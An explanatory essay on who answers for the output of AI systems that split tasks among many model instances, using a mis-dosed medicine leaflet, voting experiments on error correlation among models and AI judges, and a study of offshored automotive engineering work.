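# Accountability for the assembled output of decomposed AI systems

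## What does it mean to answer for work that was split into parts?

Accountability for decomposed AI systems is the part of AI governance that deals with who can explain the finished result of a divided task, who can correct it, and who bears the consequences if it does harm. In these systems, a developer or company splits a large task among many AI models or people, each of whom works on one part and sees little of the others. The problem is older than these systems. Political theorists were discussing it in relation to government departments by 1980, and philosophers had extended the discussion to software by the 1990s.

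Suppose a company needs a leaflet for a medicine and gives the job to three instances of a language model, which are copies that run separately with their own instructions. The dose instance looks up how much an adult should take and returns "dose 600 mg", without specifying that this is the daily total. The tablet instance looks up the tablet strength and returns "tablet 200 mg". The writing instance receives both figures and is instructed to write directions for taking the medicine three times a day. It divides 600 by 200 and writes "three tablets three times a day". A patient who follows these directions takes nine tablets a day, or 1,800 mg, which is three times the intended amount. The correct directions would have been one tablet three times a day.

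The leaflet is dangerous even though every instance followed its instructions. Both figures are correct, and so is the division if 600 mg is assumed to be a single dose.

### How a decomposed system works

A decomposition splits a task into subtasks and includes a plan for combining the answers. In an AI system, an orchestrator usually splits the task the user requests. The orchestrator may be an ordinary program or another model instance. It writes an instruction for each subtask and sends it to a component, which may be a model instance, a person, or an agent (a model that can also use tools such as a search engine). It passes some of the components' answers to other components that need them, then combines everything into one assembled output for the user. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes the same pattern of splitting, delegating and combining,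 and adds that outside services and plug-ins often take part.

A handoff is what one component passes to another, including whatever the sender took for granted and left out. The words "per day" went missing at a handoff. The orchestrator had requested only a number and a unit of mass, so that was all the writing instance received.

Large organisations work in much the same way. In a 2025 Salon interview, *Why the world stopped making sense*, the former banking regulator Dan Davies gives the example of a treasury secretary who needs to borrow money and knows only that a bond market exists. The bond traders usually don't care how their trades settle, and the people who settle them give little thought to the telephone network. Each group treats the level below as a black box that does what it should, because anyone who tried to look inside every box would never get any work done.

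There are two ways to check work of this kind. A local check judges one part against its own instructions, without sight of the rest. The dose, tablet and writing instances all pass this check. The dose instance's source does give 600 mg, and the writing instance's arithmetic is correct given the two figures and the instruction it received. A whole-output check judges the assembled output against the purpose of the original task. Here, the checker would work out what a patient who follows the leaflet would actually take and compare that with the amount the medicine's official label allows. A pharmacist who has both the leaflet and the label would find the error quickly, but a proofreader who has only the leaflet would probably miss it, because nothing in the sentence looks odd. Reading the finished text is therefore a whole-output check only if the reader also has something to compare it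 with. Factored cognition, a research programme that tries to solve hard problems through many small tasks done with little context, depends on the hope that good enough local checks can substitute for a view of the whole.

### Cause, fault, accountability and liability

People who ask who is responsible for the leaflet may have any of four things in mind.

One is causal responsibility, which means having contributed to the outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson gives the standard test in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). Someone is a cause of an outcome if it would not have happened but for what that person did or failed to do. All three instances, the orchestrator and the company meet this test. Even the tablet instance does, because without its 200 mg there would have been no "three tablets". Thompson warns against reading much into this, because an outcome always has many causal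 factors, and singling out one of them as *the* cause takes a further judgement about what we expect of people in that position.

Fault is that further judgement. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, follow the philosopher Joel Feinberg in treating blame as causation plus faulty action. Whether the dose instance acted faultily depends on the standard. It did nothing wrong by the standard of its instruction, but it fell short of the ordinary care of a pharmacist, who would never write down a dose without its period. If the instruction is the right standard, the fault lies with whoever wrote an instruction that left the period out. Cooper and colleagues find the same difficulty where developers reuse one another's machine-learning components, because it is hard to separate the producer's duty to state a component's limits from the user's duty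 to make sure that it fits. They also deny that a computer system can carry moral blame, which would make the dose instance's omission a defect and mean that we have to look for fault among people.

Accountability is a position that someone occupies. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a regulator, a court or a board of directors. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A person can be accountable without having caused anything. Cooper and colleagues note that societies sometimes assign the position to people because of their rank, their ability to explain, or their money. The manager who signs off the company's leaflets is accountable for this one, though she wrote none of it.

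Legal liability is a duty that a court can enforce, typically to pay compensation or a penalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people often conflate responsibility with liability, and miss a good deal when they consider only who must pay. The company's insurer could compensate a poisoned patient without anyone finding out where "per day" was dropped. Responsibility can also exist without liability, as when a software firm uses its terms of service to disclaim liability for a product it owns and controls.

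### A view, a power and a duty

To be accountable for a result in more than name, a person must be able to see it and correct it, and must have a duty to answer for it. The first two conditions reflect an old idea, that we answer for our actions because we can understand what bears on them and can direct our own behaviour. Lacey (2015) traces this idea to Aristotle in *Responsibility without consciousness*, a lecture on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In a passage from his book quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, Davies holds that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. The duty to answer comes from the relationship that Bovens describes, and without it even a person who can see and correct the result is not accountable for it.

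In the leaflet case, the three are separated. Suppose the orchestrator is also a model instance and a manager approves each leaflet before it goes to print.

| Party | View of the result | Power to correct it | Duty to answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose instance | None; it had one question and one source | None once it had returned its figure | None |
| Tablet instance | None; it had one question and one source | None once it had returned its figure | None |
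| Writing instance | Partial; it had the full text but no label | Some, over the wording | None |
| Orchestrator | Partial; every answer passed through it, but it compared none with the label | Yes; it could have sent a part back | None |
| Manager | Partial; she read the leaflet without the label | Yes; she could have stopped the printing | Yes |
| Patient | Partial; the patient has only the leaflet | None | None; the company owes the patient an answer |

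The manager is the only party with a duty, but she lacks an adequate view. Thompson would not readily excuse her on that ground. On his account, ignorance excuses only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive need not have foreseen the particular mistake to be responsible for it, if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Someone who prints dosage instructions assembled from separately researched fragments should expect that a unit or a period will sometimes be lost or wrong. Her duty to answer therefore includes a duty to obtain the view, in this case by fetching the label.

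Davies's law shows a limit to that argument. If the system produces a thousand leaflets an hour and the manager can neither read them nor hold them back, her signature gives the company someone to punish but nobody who can explain the output. Declaring the orchestrator accountable would not solve this. The company should program it to compare every leaflet with the label, but people must still answer for the leaflets because the orchestrator has no job to lose and no money to pay.

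### The problem of many hands

Political theorists call the trouble in the table the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980) used the term in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* for the difficulty of ascribing moral responsibility to any one official when many officials contribute in many ways to the decisions of a modern state. He considered two usual responses, hierarchical responsibility, which assigns all responsibility to the person at the top, and collective responsibility, which spreads it over the whole group. Thompson argued that both distort the idea of responsibility. He defended a personal approach, which examines what each individual caused and whether that individual acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

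Thompson's later restatement gives the reasons in more detail. If only the organisation is responsible, then its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 interviewed hundreds of people but declined to judge any individual, and Thompson objects that such an analysis gives later officials poor guidance. He also rejects the common excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If the excuse holds for one person, it also holds for every possible replacement, and then no one is responsible. He therefore adjusts the test of causation so that an act still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been available. This adjustment is important for AI systems, whose components are even easier to replace than clerks. Another copy of the dose instance would very likely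 have returned the same two words and the same number.

Thompson concedes that the personal approach has limits. After a large oil spill, one can assign every individual a fair share of blame and still find that the harm exceeds the sum of the shares. With the leaflet, the components' shares add up to almost nothing, so nearly all of the harm is left unaccounted for.

Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), and the paper by Cooper and colleagues, which she co-wrote, revisits her argument. She argued that the most visible and immediate causes of a mishap often lie away from where people made the decisions. In the leaflet, the visible cause is a sentence from the writing instance, but the decision that mattered was how to word the dose instance's instruction. Nissenbaum found many hands at four levels of a computer system. Companies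 produce software without any one person being responsible for every development decision. Within a company, separate groups build separate modules, often on top of code from outside. The finished program depends on other programs that may be unreliable or fit badly, and it runs on hardware that can also fail.

Machine learning complicates this further because developers now build on models that other firms have trained. Many people made each of those models, so the same problem recurs inside the component. The dose instance reflects choices about training data that nobody at the medicine company made or could inspect.

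When work is split into parts, the records of it can be split up too. Solozobov lists six kinds of information that an investigator would need to reconstruct an automated decision, including the context, the logic and any human override. He judges that a system of fixed rules inherently provides five of the six, and that a system of cooperating agents provides none of them fully. He scored these types of system against his own scheme, without measurements from running systems, so his scores are best read as a prediction of where evidence will be missing.

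Diffusion of responsibility, a similar-sounding term from psychology, is the tendency of people to do less when they believe that others are present who could act. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, participants heard what seemed to be another participant having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85 per cent tried to help, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed four others were listening. The problem of many hands can arise even when nobody reduces their effort. Each instance in the leaflet case did all that its instructions required and would have done the same had it been the only one running. Speaking to one bystander by name helps against diffusion, but singling out the dose instance would not have shown it what the writing instance was about to do with its figure. The two problems can occur together. If the company hires three proofreaders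 for the leaflet, each may read a little less carefully because of the other two.

An organisation can turn all this, intentionally or not, into what Davies calls an "accountability sink" in *The Unaccountability Machine*. A rule book or standard procedure determines a decision, so no identifiable person is responsible for it. The sink works by preventing the people hurt by a decision from changing how the system operates. A patient who telephones about the leaflet, for example, reaches a help desk that cannot alter it. Davies does not condemn every such arrangement. He told Salon that a judge who defers to written rules over personal prejudice is doing exactly what we want.

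Thompson would have investigators ask who caused the harm, but also who set up the organisational structure that made it likely, and who had the knowledge and authority to change that structure. He admits that the problem of many hands recurs here, because structures grow out of many decisions over many years, and knowledge of a defect and the power to fix it may have belonged to different people. He therefore proposes appointing overseers in advance whose specific job is to watch the structure and change it, so that it will be clear whom to blame if they neglect it. For the medicine company, this would mean a person who is responsible for the decomposition and could have changed the dose instance's instruction to request an amount *and* a period. Such a person needs to be independent and to know the system well, and Thompson recognises that these requirements are in tension. The engineer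 who best understands how the orchestrator splits a task is quite likely to have written the orchestrator.

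## How can every part be right and the whole wrong?

In the leaflet case, no component broke its instructions. In most failures of divided work, though, some part is wrong, and this becomes more likely as the number of parts grows. Suppose that each step of a task succeeds 99 per cent of the time, that steps fail independently, and that a single failed step ruins the result. The chance that every step succeeds is about 98 per cent for two steps (0.99 × 0.99), about 37 per cent for 100 steps (0.99^100), and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

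*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that AI agents' success on long tasks falls geometrically with the number of steps, roughly as the multiplication predicts. When the agents had to choose their own actions and use tools, every model in the study collapsed within a modest number of steps. The risk of failure per step also grew during a run, so multiplying from an agent's results on short tasks overestimates its success on long ones.

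The multiplication can also be too pessimistic, because an agent or its user sometimes notices a mistake and undoes it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which covers three domains where agents are already used, attributes failure on long tasks more to a first error that the agent can't see, and so never corrects, than to the number of errors. If so, catching the first error early matters more than slightly reducing the number of errors.

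### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system that checks every step by voting. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading models that tried to write out the whole solution rarely got beyond five or six disks.

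The system gives each model instance a single move to make. The instance receives the rules, a procedure for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns its move and the new position, which the program passes to the next instance. Several instances answer the same step, and the program collects answers until one leads every other by k votes. It discards any reply that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words). The length limit is there because long replies were wrong more often, roughly one time in ten above about 700 tokens, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter replies.

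The chance that a vote picks the right answer follows from a short argument. Suppose that only two answers ever turn up, the right one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p, and that the votes are independent. Whenever the right answer wins, it has exactly k more votes than the wrong one. If we swap every vote in that sequence, we get a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and its probability is smaller by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. The odds in favour of the right answer are therefore p^k to (1 − p)^k, and the step succeeds with probability

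p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 0.99, the odds are 99 to 1 for a single vote and 99 × 99 × 99 to 1 for a lead of three.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that a million steps all go right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the lead from three to four takes only about a third more votes. Each extra vote of lead allows a task 99 times as long at the same reliability, so the required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Assuming a single possible wrong answer is cautious, because several would split the wrong votes.

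This works only if the subtasks are small. If an instance made 1,000 moves at a time, with a 99% chance of getting each one right, it would produce a fully correct sequence about once in 23,000 attempts. The program would have to generate an enormous number of useless answers before the right one pulled ahead. Meyerson and colleagues show that the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per instance.

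The full run used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, with k = 3. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

It had a good deal of help, though, because the researchers chose a puzzle with a known solution, wrote the solution procedure into every prompt, and fixed the split at one move per instance. They were testing whether models can carry out a plan, and they leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can split this way. The puzzle also makes handoffs unusually easy, because the next instance needs only the previous move and the position of the disks. This may be why a narrow view did no harm here, whereas *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* found that limiting what an agent could see of its earlier work made its success fall faster. In most work, a later step needs something from an earlier one that nobody thought to pass on.

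### When the voters share a mistake

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, so that one wrong vote on a step doesn't change the chance that the next is wrong. But even when accuracy averages 99 per cent, most instances may go wrong on a few steps, and voting makes the results on those steps worse. If a single vote on a step is right only 40 per cent of the time, requiring a lead of three votes reduces that to 23 per cent, and a lead of four reduces it to 16 per cent. One such step in a million would probably make the whole solution wrong.

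The Hanoi run came fairly close to this at step 10,241, which took 18 votes to settle. In two of the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, the instance read the list of disks on the third peg from the wrong end, so it moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. Both replies gave the same wrong move but wrote the resulting position differently, so their votes were counted separately, which helped the right answer. Elsewhere in the run, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, although discarding suspect replies removed some of these cases.

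Software engineers ran into the same difficulty with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently and the versions vote on each output. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, then ran the versions on a million random inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this to shared readings of ambiguous specifications, common design strategies and similar habits of reasoning.

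In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three given points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form an obtuse triangle. Programs from different agents and in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

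Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three that decided by majority. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. A majority vote can overrule one bad program but cannot correct a mistake that most of the group shares, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

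*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one set of exam-style questions with four options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, where random choice would give 33 per cent. On another set, mostly with ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. People would also agree more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But agreement was higher among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

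In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity of two models by taking their observed agreement, subtracting the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and dividing by the largest excess possible. Across 130 models, similarity between different developers' models rose with accuracy. Question difficulty probably explains little of this trend. Strong models may miss only the hardest questions, and those may have especially tempting wrong options, but similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The researchers could measure similarity only on multiple-choice tasks, and the pattern may be different in long written work.

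These results apply to cross-checking as much as to voting. A model that marks another model's work without an answer key will accept any mistake it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrate models less accurate than themselves for this reason. In the experiments by Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model right 67 per cent of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. The preference for similar models remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

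Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of such judges provides. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, then k judges provide about k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. Kohli measured φ at 0.39, so the nine judges provided about 2.2, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent, whereas independent judges with the same individual abilities would have reached about 94 per cent.

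When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02 per cent. Some of these errors may come from sentences that people also find ambiguous, but on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel was still worth only about 2.7 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Kohli calls the results a snapshot of the models tested and notes that they cover only classification and choices between two answers. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, had a similar result. Its best panel of three beat its best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.

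Voting therefore works well against random slips, which were most of the errors in the Hanoi run, but poorly against shared misunderstandings. If a company has three models check a report and all three approve it, the company should give their agreement less weight than it would give three independent opinions.

### Faults that no part contains

Even with perfectly independent voters, voting cannot repair a bad split, because it only selects the answer that best fits the instruction. Raising k makes the system more certain to carry out the plan, even if the plan is wrong. Under the procedure in the Hanoi prompts, each instance moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move was of another disk, and otherwise makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. This takes an even number of disks to the third peg, but it would take 21 disks to the second. Every vote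 could be unanimous, and after about two million correct answers the puzzle would still be unsolved.

In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues let models vote on the split itself. Some instances proposed ways to break up the problem, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem in the test and about 95 per cent of the six-digit ones. This can work when most voters recognise a good split, and multiplication is a favourable case because schools teach people how to break it up. Meyerson and colleagues also argue that tiny steps make a system easier to audit, since each instance can see and affect very little. That is plausible for an audit of individual instances, but because each one sees so little, none can notice that the stack is moving to the wrong peg.

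Splitting a task among components can fail in several ways even when no component makes an error. Suppose a company asks a system of model instances to plan a two-day workshop abroad.

The components may make *mismatched assumptions at a handoff*, as they did with the leaflet's daily dose. For example, one instance might schedule the opening talk for 9:00 in the host city while another books a remote speaker's video link for 9:00 at head office. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, the missile program's specification similarly left open whether to measure an angle from the inside or from the outside. The two methods agree in exact arithmetic, but the specification also required programs to treat nearly equal numbers as equal, which sometimes makes the results differ. Because each agent wrote a whole program, the researchers could count one reading as a failure. If two components of one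 system had adopted different readings, both choices would have been defensible under the specification.

There may also be *a subtask that nobody was assigned*. The speakers need visas, but the orchestrator never asked anyone to arrange them. Local checks cover only the parts that exist, so they can't reveal a missing one. Someone has to compare the list of subtasks with what the workshop requires, and must know or find out that it requires visas.

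Finally, the parts may be *acceptable one by one but inconsistent together*. Suppose the workshop has a budget of £10,000. The flights cost £5,000, the hotel £4,000 and the venue £4,000, and each instance followed its instruction to spend no more than £5,000. No instance misread anything and nothing is missing, but the plan costs £13,000. Comparing the parts in pairs would not reveal the problem, because any two of them fit within the budget. We also can't say which part is wrong, since cutting £3,000 from any of them would solve the problem.

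People can also assemble something harmful from parts that each look harmless.

### Three judges and two premises

The overspent budget has a counterpart in logic that philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Three judges must decide whether a gardener broke a contract by mowing over a client's roses. They agree that he is legally liable if and only if he mowed over the roses *and* the contract forbade it, but they disagree about the facts.

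| | Did he mow over the roses? | Did the contract forbid it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but majorities hold that he mowed over the roses, that the contract forbade it, and that he is not liable. As with the budget, any two of these positions can be true together, but not all three. The problem can occur even with larger majorities. If a decision depends on three conditions, and three separate groups, each with 20 per cent of people, reject a different one, every condition has 80 per cent support but only 40 per cent of people believe that all three are met.

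List and Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No method can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers for the group if it must work for any consistent opinions the judges may hold, give every judge equal weight, and settle every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question.

A group therefore faces a tradeoff. The judges can vote on the premises and derive the verdict from them, which makes the gardener liable, or vote on the verdict alone, which does not. Voting on the premises gives reasons for the verdict, and it makes sense if people are better at judging each question of fact than the whole case, but it produces a verdict that two of the three judges reject. Voting on the verdict follows what most judges believe about the case, but the court then cannot justify the verdict by pointing to a premise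 that most of them deny.

The way a decomposed system splits the task settles this choice, often without anyone having thought about it. If the orchestrator has one group of instances vote on the mowing and another on the contract, then applies the law to the two results, it uses the premise-based method. If it puts the whole case to every instance and counts the verdicts, it uses the other method. The same individual opinions make the gardener liable under the first design but not under the second, so the verdict depends on how the designer split the task.

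The premise-based method can even produce a verdict that none of the judges accepts. Suppose that liability also requires the client to have suffered a loss, and that each of the three judges rejects a different premise. Every premise then passes by two votes to one, and the court finds the gardener liable although all three judges think he is not. If he asks them to explain the decision, none of them can defend it, because each accepts only two of the three premises it requires.

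## What happened to responsibility for quality when engineering tasks were sent offshore?

Once engineering work consisted largely of computer files, it became practical for a company to offshore a few hours of it, or send it to another country. An engineer who does one task for a colleague on another continent may not even know what the result is for. Leonardi and Bailey (2008), in *Transformational Technologies and the Creation of New Work Practices*, studied this arrangement at a car maker they call International Automobile Corporation.

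Car makers had long sent whole functions abroad, such as all the engineering design of a vehicle, and got back a finished design. This company divided the work into smaller tasks. In 2003 it opened a centre in India that had no vehicle of its own and only did tasks for the company's other centres. Most of the tasks came from performance engineers, who use computer simulations to test things such as how a vehicle will behave in a crash. One manager compared this to sending a bumper abroad with free postage.

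Leonardi, Bailey and an assistant spent a total of 10.5 months watching people work in Mexico, the United States and India, and interviewed 65 engineers, coordinators and managers. They surveyed every engineer at the Mexican and US centres who had sent work to India, and 118 of 122 replied. They also obtained two managers' logs, which covered 163 tasks over two years.

### Sound models of the wrong thing

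Before running a crash simulation, an engineer turns the design drawings into a mesh, which divides each surface into small triangles or rectangles. The computer then calculates what happens at their corners. Smaller shapes give a more precise answer but take longer to compute, and halving the length of their sides quadruples their number. So engineers use a fine mesh where the test needs detail and a coarse one elsewhere. Many meshes can represent the same vehicle correctly, and the right one depends on the test.

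The company's software could find many errors in a model, but it could not check whether a technically sound model suited the analysis. One US coordinator opened a model intended for a frontal crash and found a 5 mm mesh on the rear door. Only the front of the vehicle needed that much detail, and the extra detail would have made the simulation take far too long. He expected to spend three or four hours making the mesh coarser. Another coordinator remembered a truck model that came back with a fuel pipe and a fuel door on both sides, because the engineer had modelled one half and mirrored it in the software.

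These automatic checks were even narrower than the local checks described earlier, because they compared a model with general modelling rules and not with the requirements of the task. Better instructions might have prevented the mesh error by giving a size for each part of the vehicle. The fuel error is harder to prevent that way, because few people would think to tell an automotive engineer that a truck has its fuel door on only one side. But most of the Indian engineers had grown up in families without a car, and many had never driven one.

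The Indian engineers had the same kind of degree as their colleagues in Mexico and the United States and were just as good with the software. Part of what they lacked was implicit knowledge, Leonardi and Bailey's term for knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been. An experienced engineer who opens a model and sees tiny shapes at the front will guess that its maker wanted to study a frontal crash. The managers expected the Indian engineers to read models in the same way and so thought a brief request form would be enough.

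### The extra work

The two home centres organised the exchange differently. In Mexico, an engineer who wanted to send a task found a suitable engineer in India and worked with that person directly until the work was satisfactory. In the United States, three coordinators handled nearly all of the contact. They had first come as representatives of Indian consulting firms that the US centre used before 2003, and they stayed when the company opened its own centre in India.

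Leonardi and Bailey identified five kinds of work that the brief request form had not eliminated.

| Work | Who did it in Mexico | Who did it in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Defining requirements | The sending engineer | Mainly a coordinator |
| Monitoring progress | The sending engineer | Mainly a coordinator |
| Fixing returned work | The sending engineer | Mainly a coordinator |
| Routing tasks to available staff | Nobody | A coordinator |
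| Filtering out faulty work | Nobody | A coordinator |

*Defining requirements* took more effort than anyone had expected. One Mexican engineer started with the standard form, but the jobs always came back with problems. He then tried emails followed by telephone calls, which helped. Slides with pictures of his earlier models and arrows pointing to the features that mattered worked best, but he complained that they took "a hell of a lot of time". He had to anticipate every difficulty and explain how to handle it, whereas he could have dealt with difficulties as they arose if he had done the job himself.

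Coordinators had to monitor progress by phone and email because the engineers in India kept unfinished models on their own servers, where nobody at the home centres could see them. On one call, a coordinator heard that a model was going very well. He learned that it would be two or three days late only when he asked about the schedule.

*Fixing returns* meant repairing faulty models, such as the one with the fine mesh. *Routing tasks* depended on knowing how busy the Indian centre was, which the coordinators learned in a weekly conference call. They could then reserve staff for a batch of jobs. A Mexican engineer who saw only her own tasks could not tell whether a model was late because someone was confused or because the centre was overloaded.

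*Filtering quality* meant comparing each returned model with the sender's requirements and sending it back to India if it fell short. The coordinators aimed to deliver work almost free of errors, so US engineers rarely saw a model as it had arrived.

### Why the US engineers were happier

US engineers rated the quality and speed of the Indian centre's work, and the time it saved them, far more highly than Mexican engineers did. An engineer's site accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in the quality ratings. Yet the same centre served both sites, and the logs show no significant difference between the sites in how late tasks were compared with the senders' estimates.

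Leonardi and Bailey attribute the gap in ratings to who did the extra work. Engineers thought the arrangement was more effective the less often they had to define requirements, monitor progress or fix returned work. At the busiest time, one Mexican engineer spent almost four hours a day making sure that work in India was going well. A US engineer called offshoring "pretty easy", but he was judging work that coordinators had already repaired or sent back to be redone. In a separate analysis of the US site, filtering was significantly correlated with perceived performance, while routing was not.

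The logs complicate this explanation. Engineers also rated individual tasks more favourably under the US arrangement, but the site accounted for only 15 per cent of the variation in these ratings. Leonardi and Bailey don't give separate averages for the hours that engineers at each site spent on communication and repairs, but the overall averages and the size of the difference between sites imply about 13 hours per task in Mexico and 8 in the United States. However, senders expected the Mexican tasks to take much longer, at 125.6 hours on average compared with 49.7 for the US tasks. By this estimate, communication and repairs took Mexican engineers about 11 per cent of a task's expected length and US engineers about 16 per cent.

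So the Mexican engineers may have got more work done per hour of their own time, even though they liked the arrangement less. The estimate also suggests that the US engineers did a fair amount of repair work themselves. That doesn't fit well with the observers' impression that the US engineers did little beyond describing the task. The estimate leaves out the coordinators' hours, which the US log did not record.

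### What the Indian engineers lost

The coordinators were an obstacle for the engineers in India. An Indian engineer's question about an unstated assumption went through the coordinator to the US engineer, and the answer came back the same way. This was slow, and the Indian engineers also feared it was inaccurate. A coordinator with a background in vehicle structures might pass on a question about crash testing without knowing which approximations were acceptable. Leonardi and Bailey conclude that the coordinators in practice acted as "knowledge blockers" because they could pass knowledge on but could not explain it.

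An Indian engineer working with Mexico could study a colleague's model and then ask her why she had built it that way. Sometimes the Mexican engineer fixed a fault on the spot and asked for something more complex next. The Indian engineers wanted larger and harder tasks, partly to show that their centre deserved the same standing as the others, and they believed direct contact would get them. The difference in expected hours fits this belief but doesn't prove it, because long tasks aren't necessarily hard and the two centres may have had different kinds of work to send.

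As a compromise, Leonardi and Bailey suggest that a company could start with direct contact, accept that its own engineers will be less productive while they teach, and bring in coordinators once the offshore engineers can interpret the models without help.

### The checkers whom managers wanted to remove

The US managers thought the coordinators were unnecessary and were trying to abolish the role. They reasoned that go-betweens had been useful with outside consulting firms, but engineers in the same company could work together using a short form. They were largely unaware of the routing and filtering. A manager who relied on the log would have seen how long US engineers spent on repairs, but not how many faults the coordinators had dealt with first.

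In the terms used for the medicine leaflet, the coordinators had a good view of the returned work and the power to correct it, but the strong duty they felt was to keep the US engineers satisfied. In the early days they had needed to sell their firms' abilities, and they still thought an unhappy engineer meant they had done their job badly. Repairing a fault helped keep the engineers satisfied, while reporting it might have displeased them. The engineers and managers who had to answer for the vehicle saw mostly what the coordinators let through.

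This doesn't mean that the vehicles were unsafe, because the coordinators caught the mesh error and the extra fuel door. They did more than their managers knew, whereas in diffusion of responsibility people do less because others might act. But a high rating could mean either that the Indian centre did good work or that the coordinators had repaired bad work, and the managers needed to know which before abolishing the role. If they took high ratings as proof of good work and removed the coordinators, the faults would reach engineers who had had little reason to look for them.

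The Mexican engineers saw the faults but did not necessarily understand the cause. One thought that the Indian engineers either paid too little attention to detail or weren't very skilled. A coordinator who knew Indian engineering firms from the inside blamed small faults on a lack of time. Leonardi and Bailey mostly blame a lack of experience and poorly explained requirements, which more skill with the software or more time would not necessarily have fixed.

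Leonardi and Bailey's evidence is limited to one company, and the two home centres differed in their history as well as in whether they used coordinators. The ratings record what engineers thought of the work, and nobody counted the faulty models that got past the coordinators and the engineers. They also had no data on costs, so they could not say whether the coordinators were worth their salaries.

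### Clean splits and common ground

*Offshoring and the global distribution of work* (Kumar, van Fenema and von Glinow, 2009) explains why it is hard for managers to split work more cleanly so that each piece needs less explanation. The standard theory of how tasks depend on one another dates from the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers mostly had factories and simple offices in mind. People on one factory floor could watch the product take shape and adjust to one another without a formal message. People working far apart cannot do this, and the state of software or a research project is even harder to see. Kumar and colleagues therefore add the idea of integration interdependence, meaning that people working in parallel still depend on one another because someone has to put their results together.

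They also borrow the idea of "sticky" information, which is hard to move from the people who have it to the people who need it. Leonardi and Bailey deny that the knowledge at the car maker was of this kind. The sending engineers could put it into words, and instructions from Mexico looked just like those from the United States. There was simply a vast amount of knowledge to explain. They compare this to what artificial intelligence researchers call the common-sense problem, the difficulty of spelling out every basic step to a person or machine with little experience of an activity.

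A worker who cannot see the product may lack some information. In *Offshoring digital work, but not physical output*, Meyer, Pierce and colleagues consider this problem in automotive engineering and graphic design, where the digital work can go abroad while the physical output stays behind. At Leonardi and Bailey's car maker, engineers sometimes adjusted a model to better match the results of a physical test. An engineer in India who could not examine the crashed car would have to rely on a colleague to describe where the model had gone wrong. A designer who lays out a cereal box on a screen but never holds the printed box is in a similar position.

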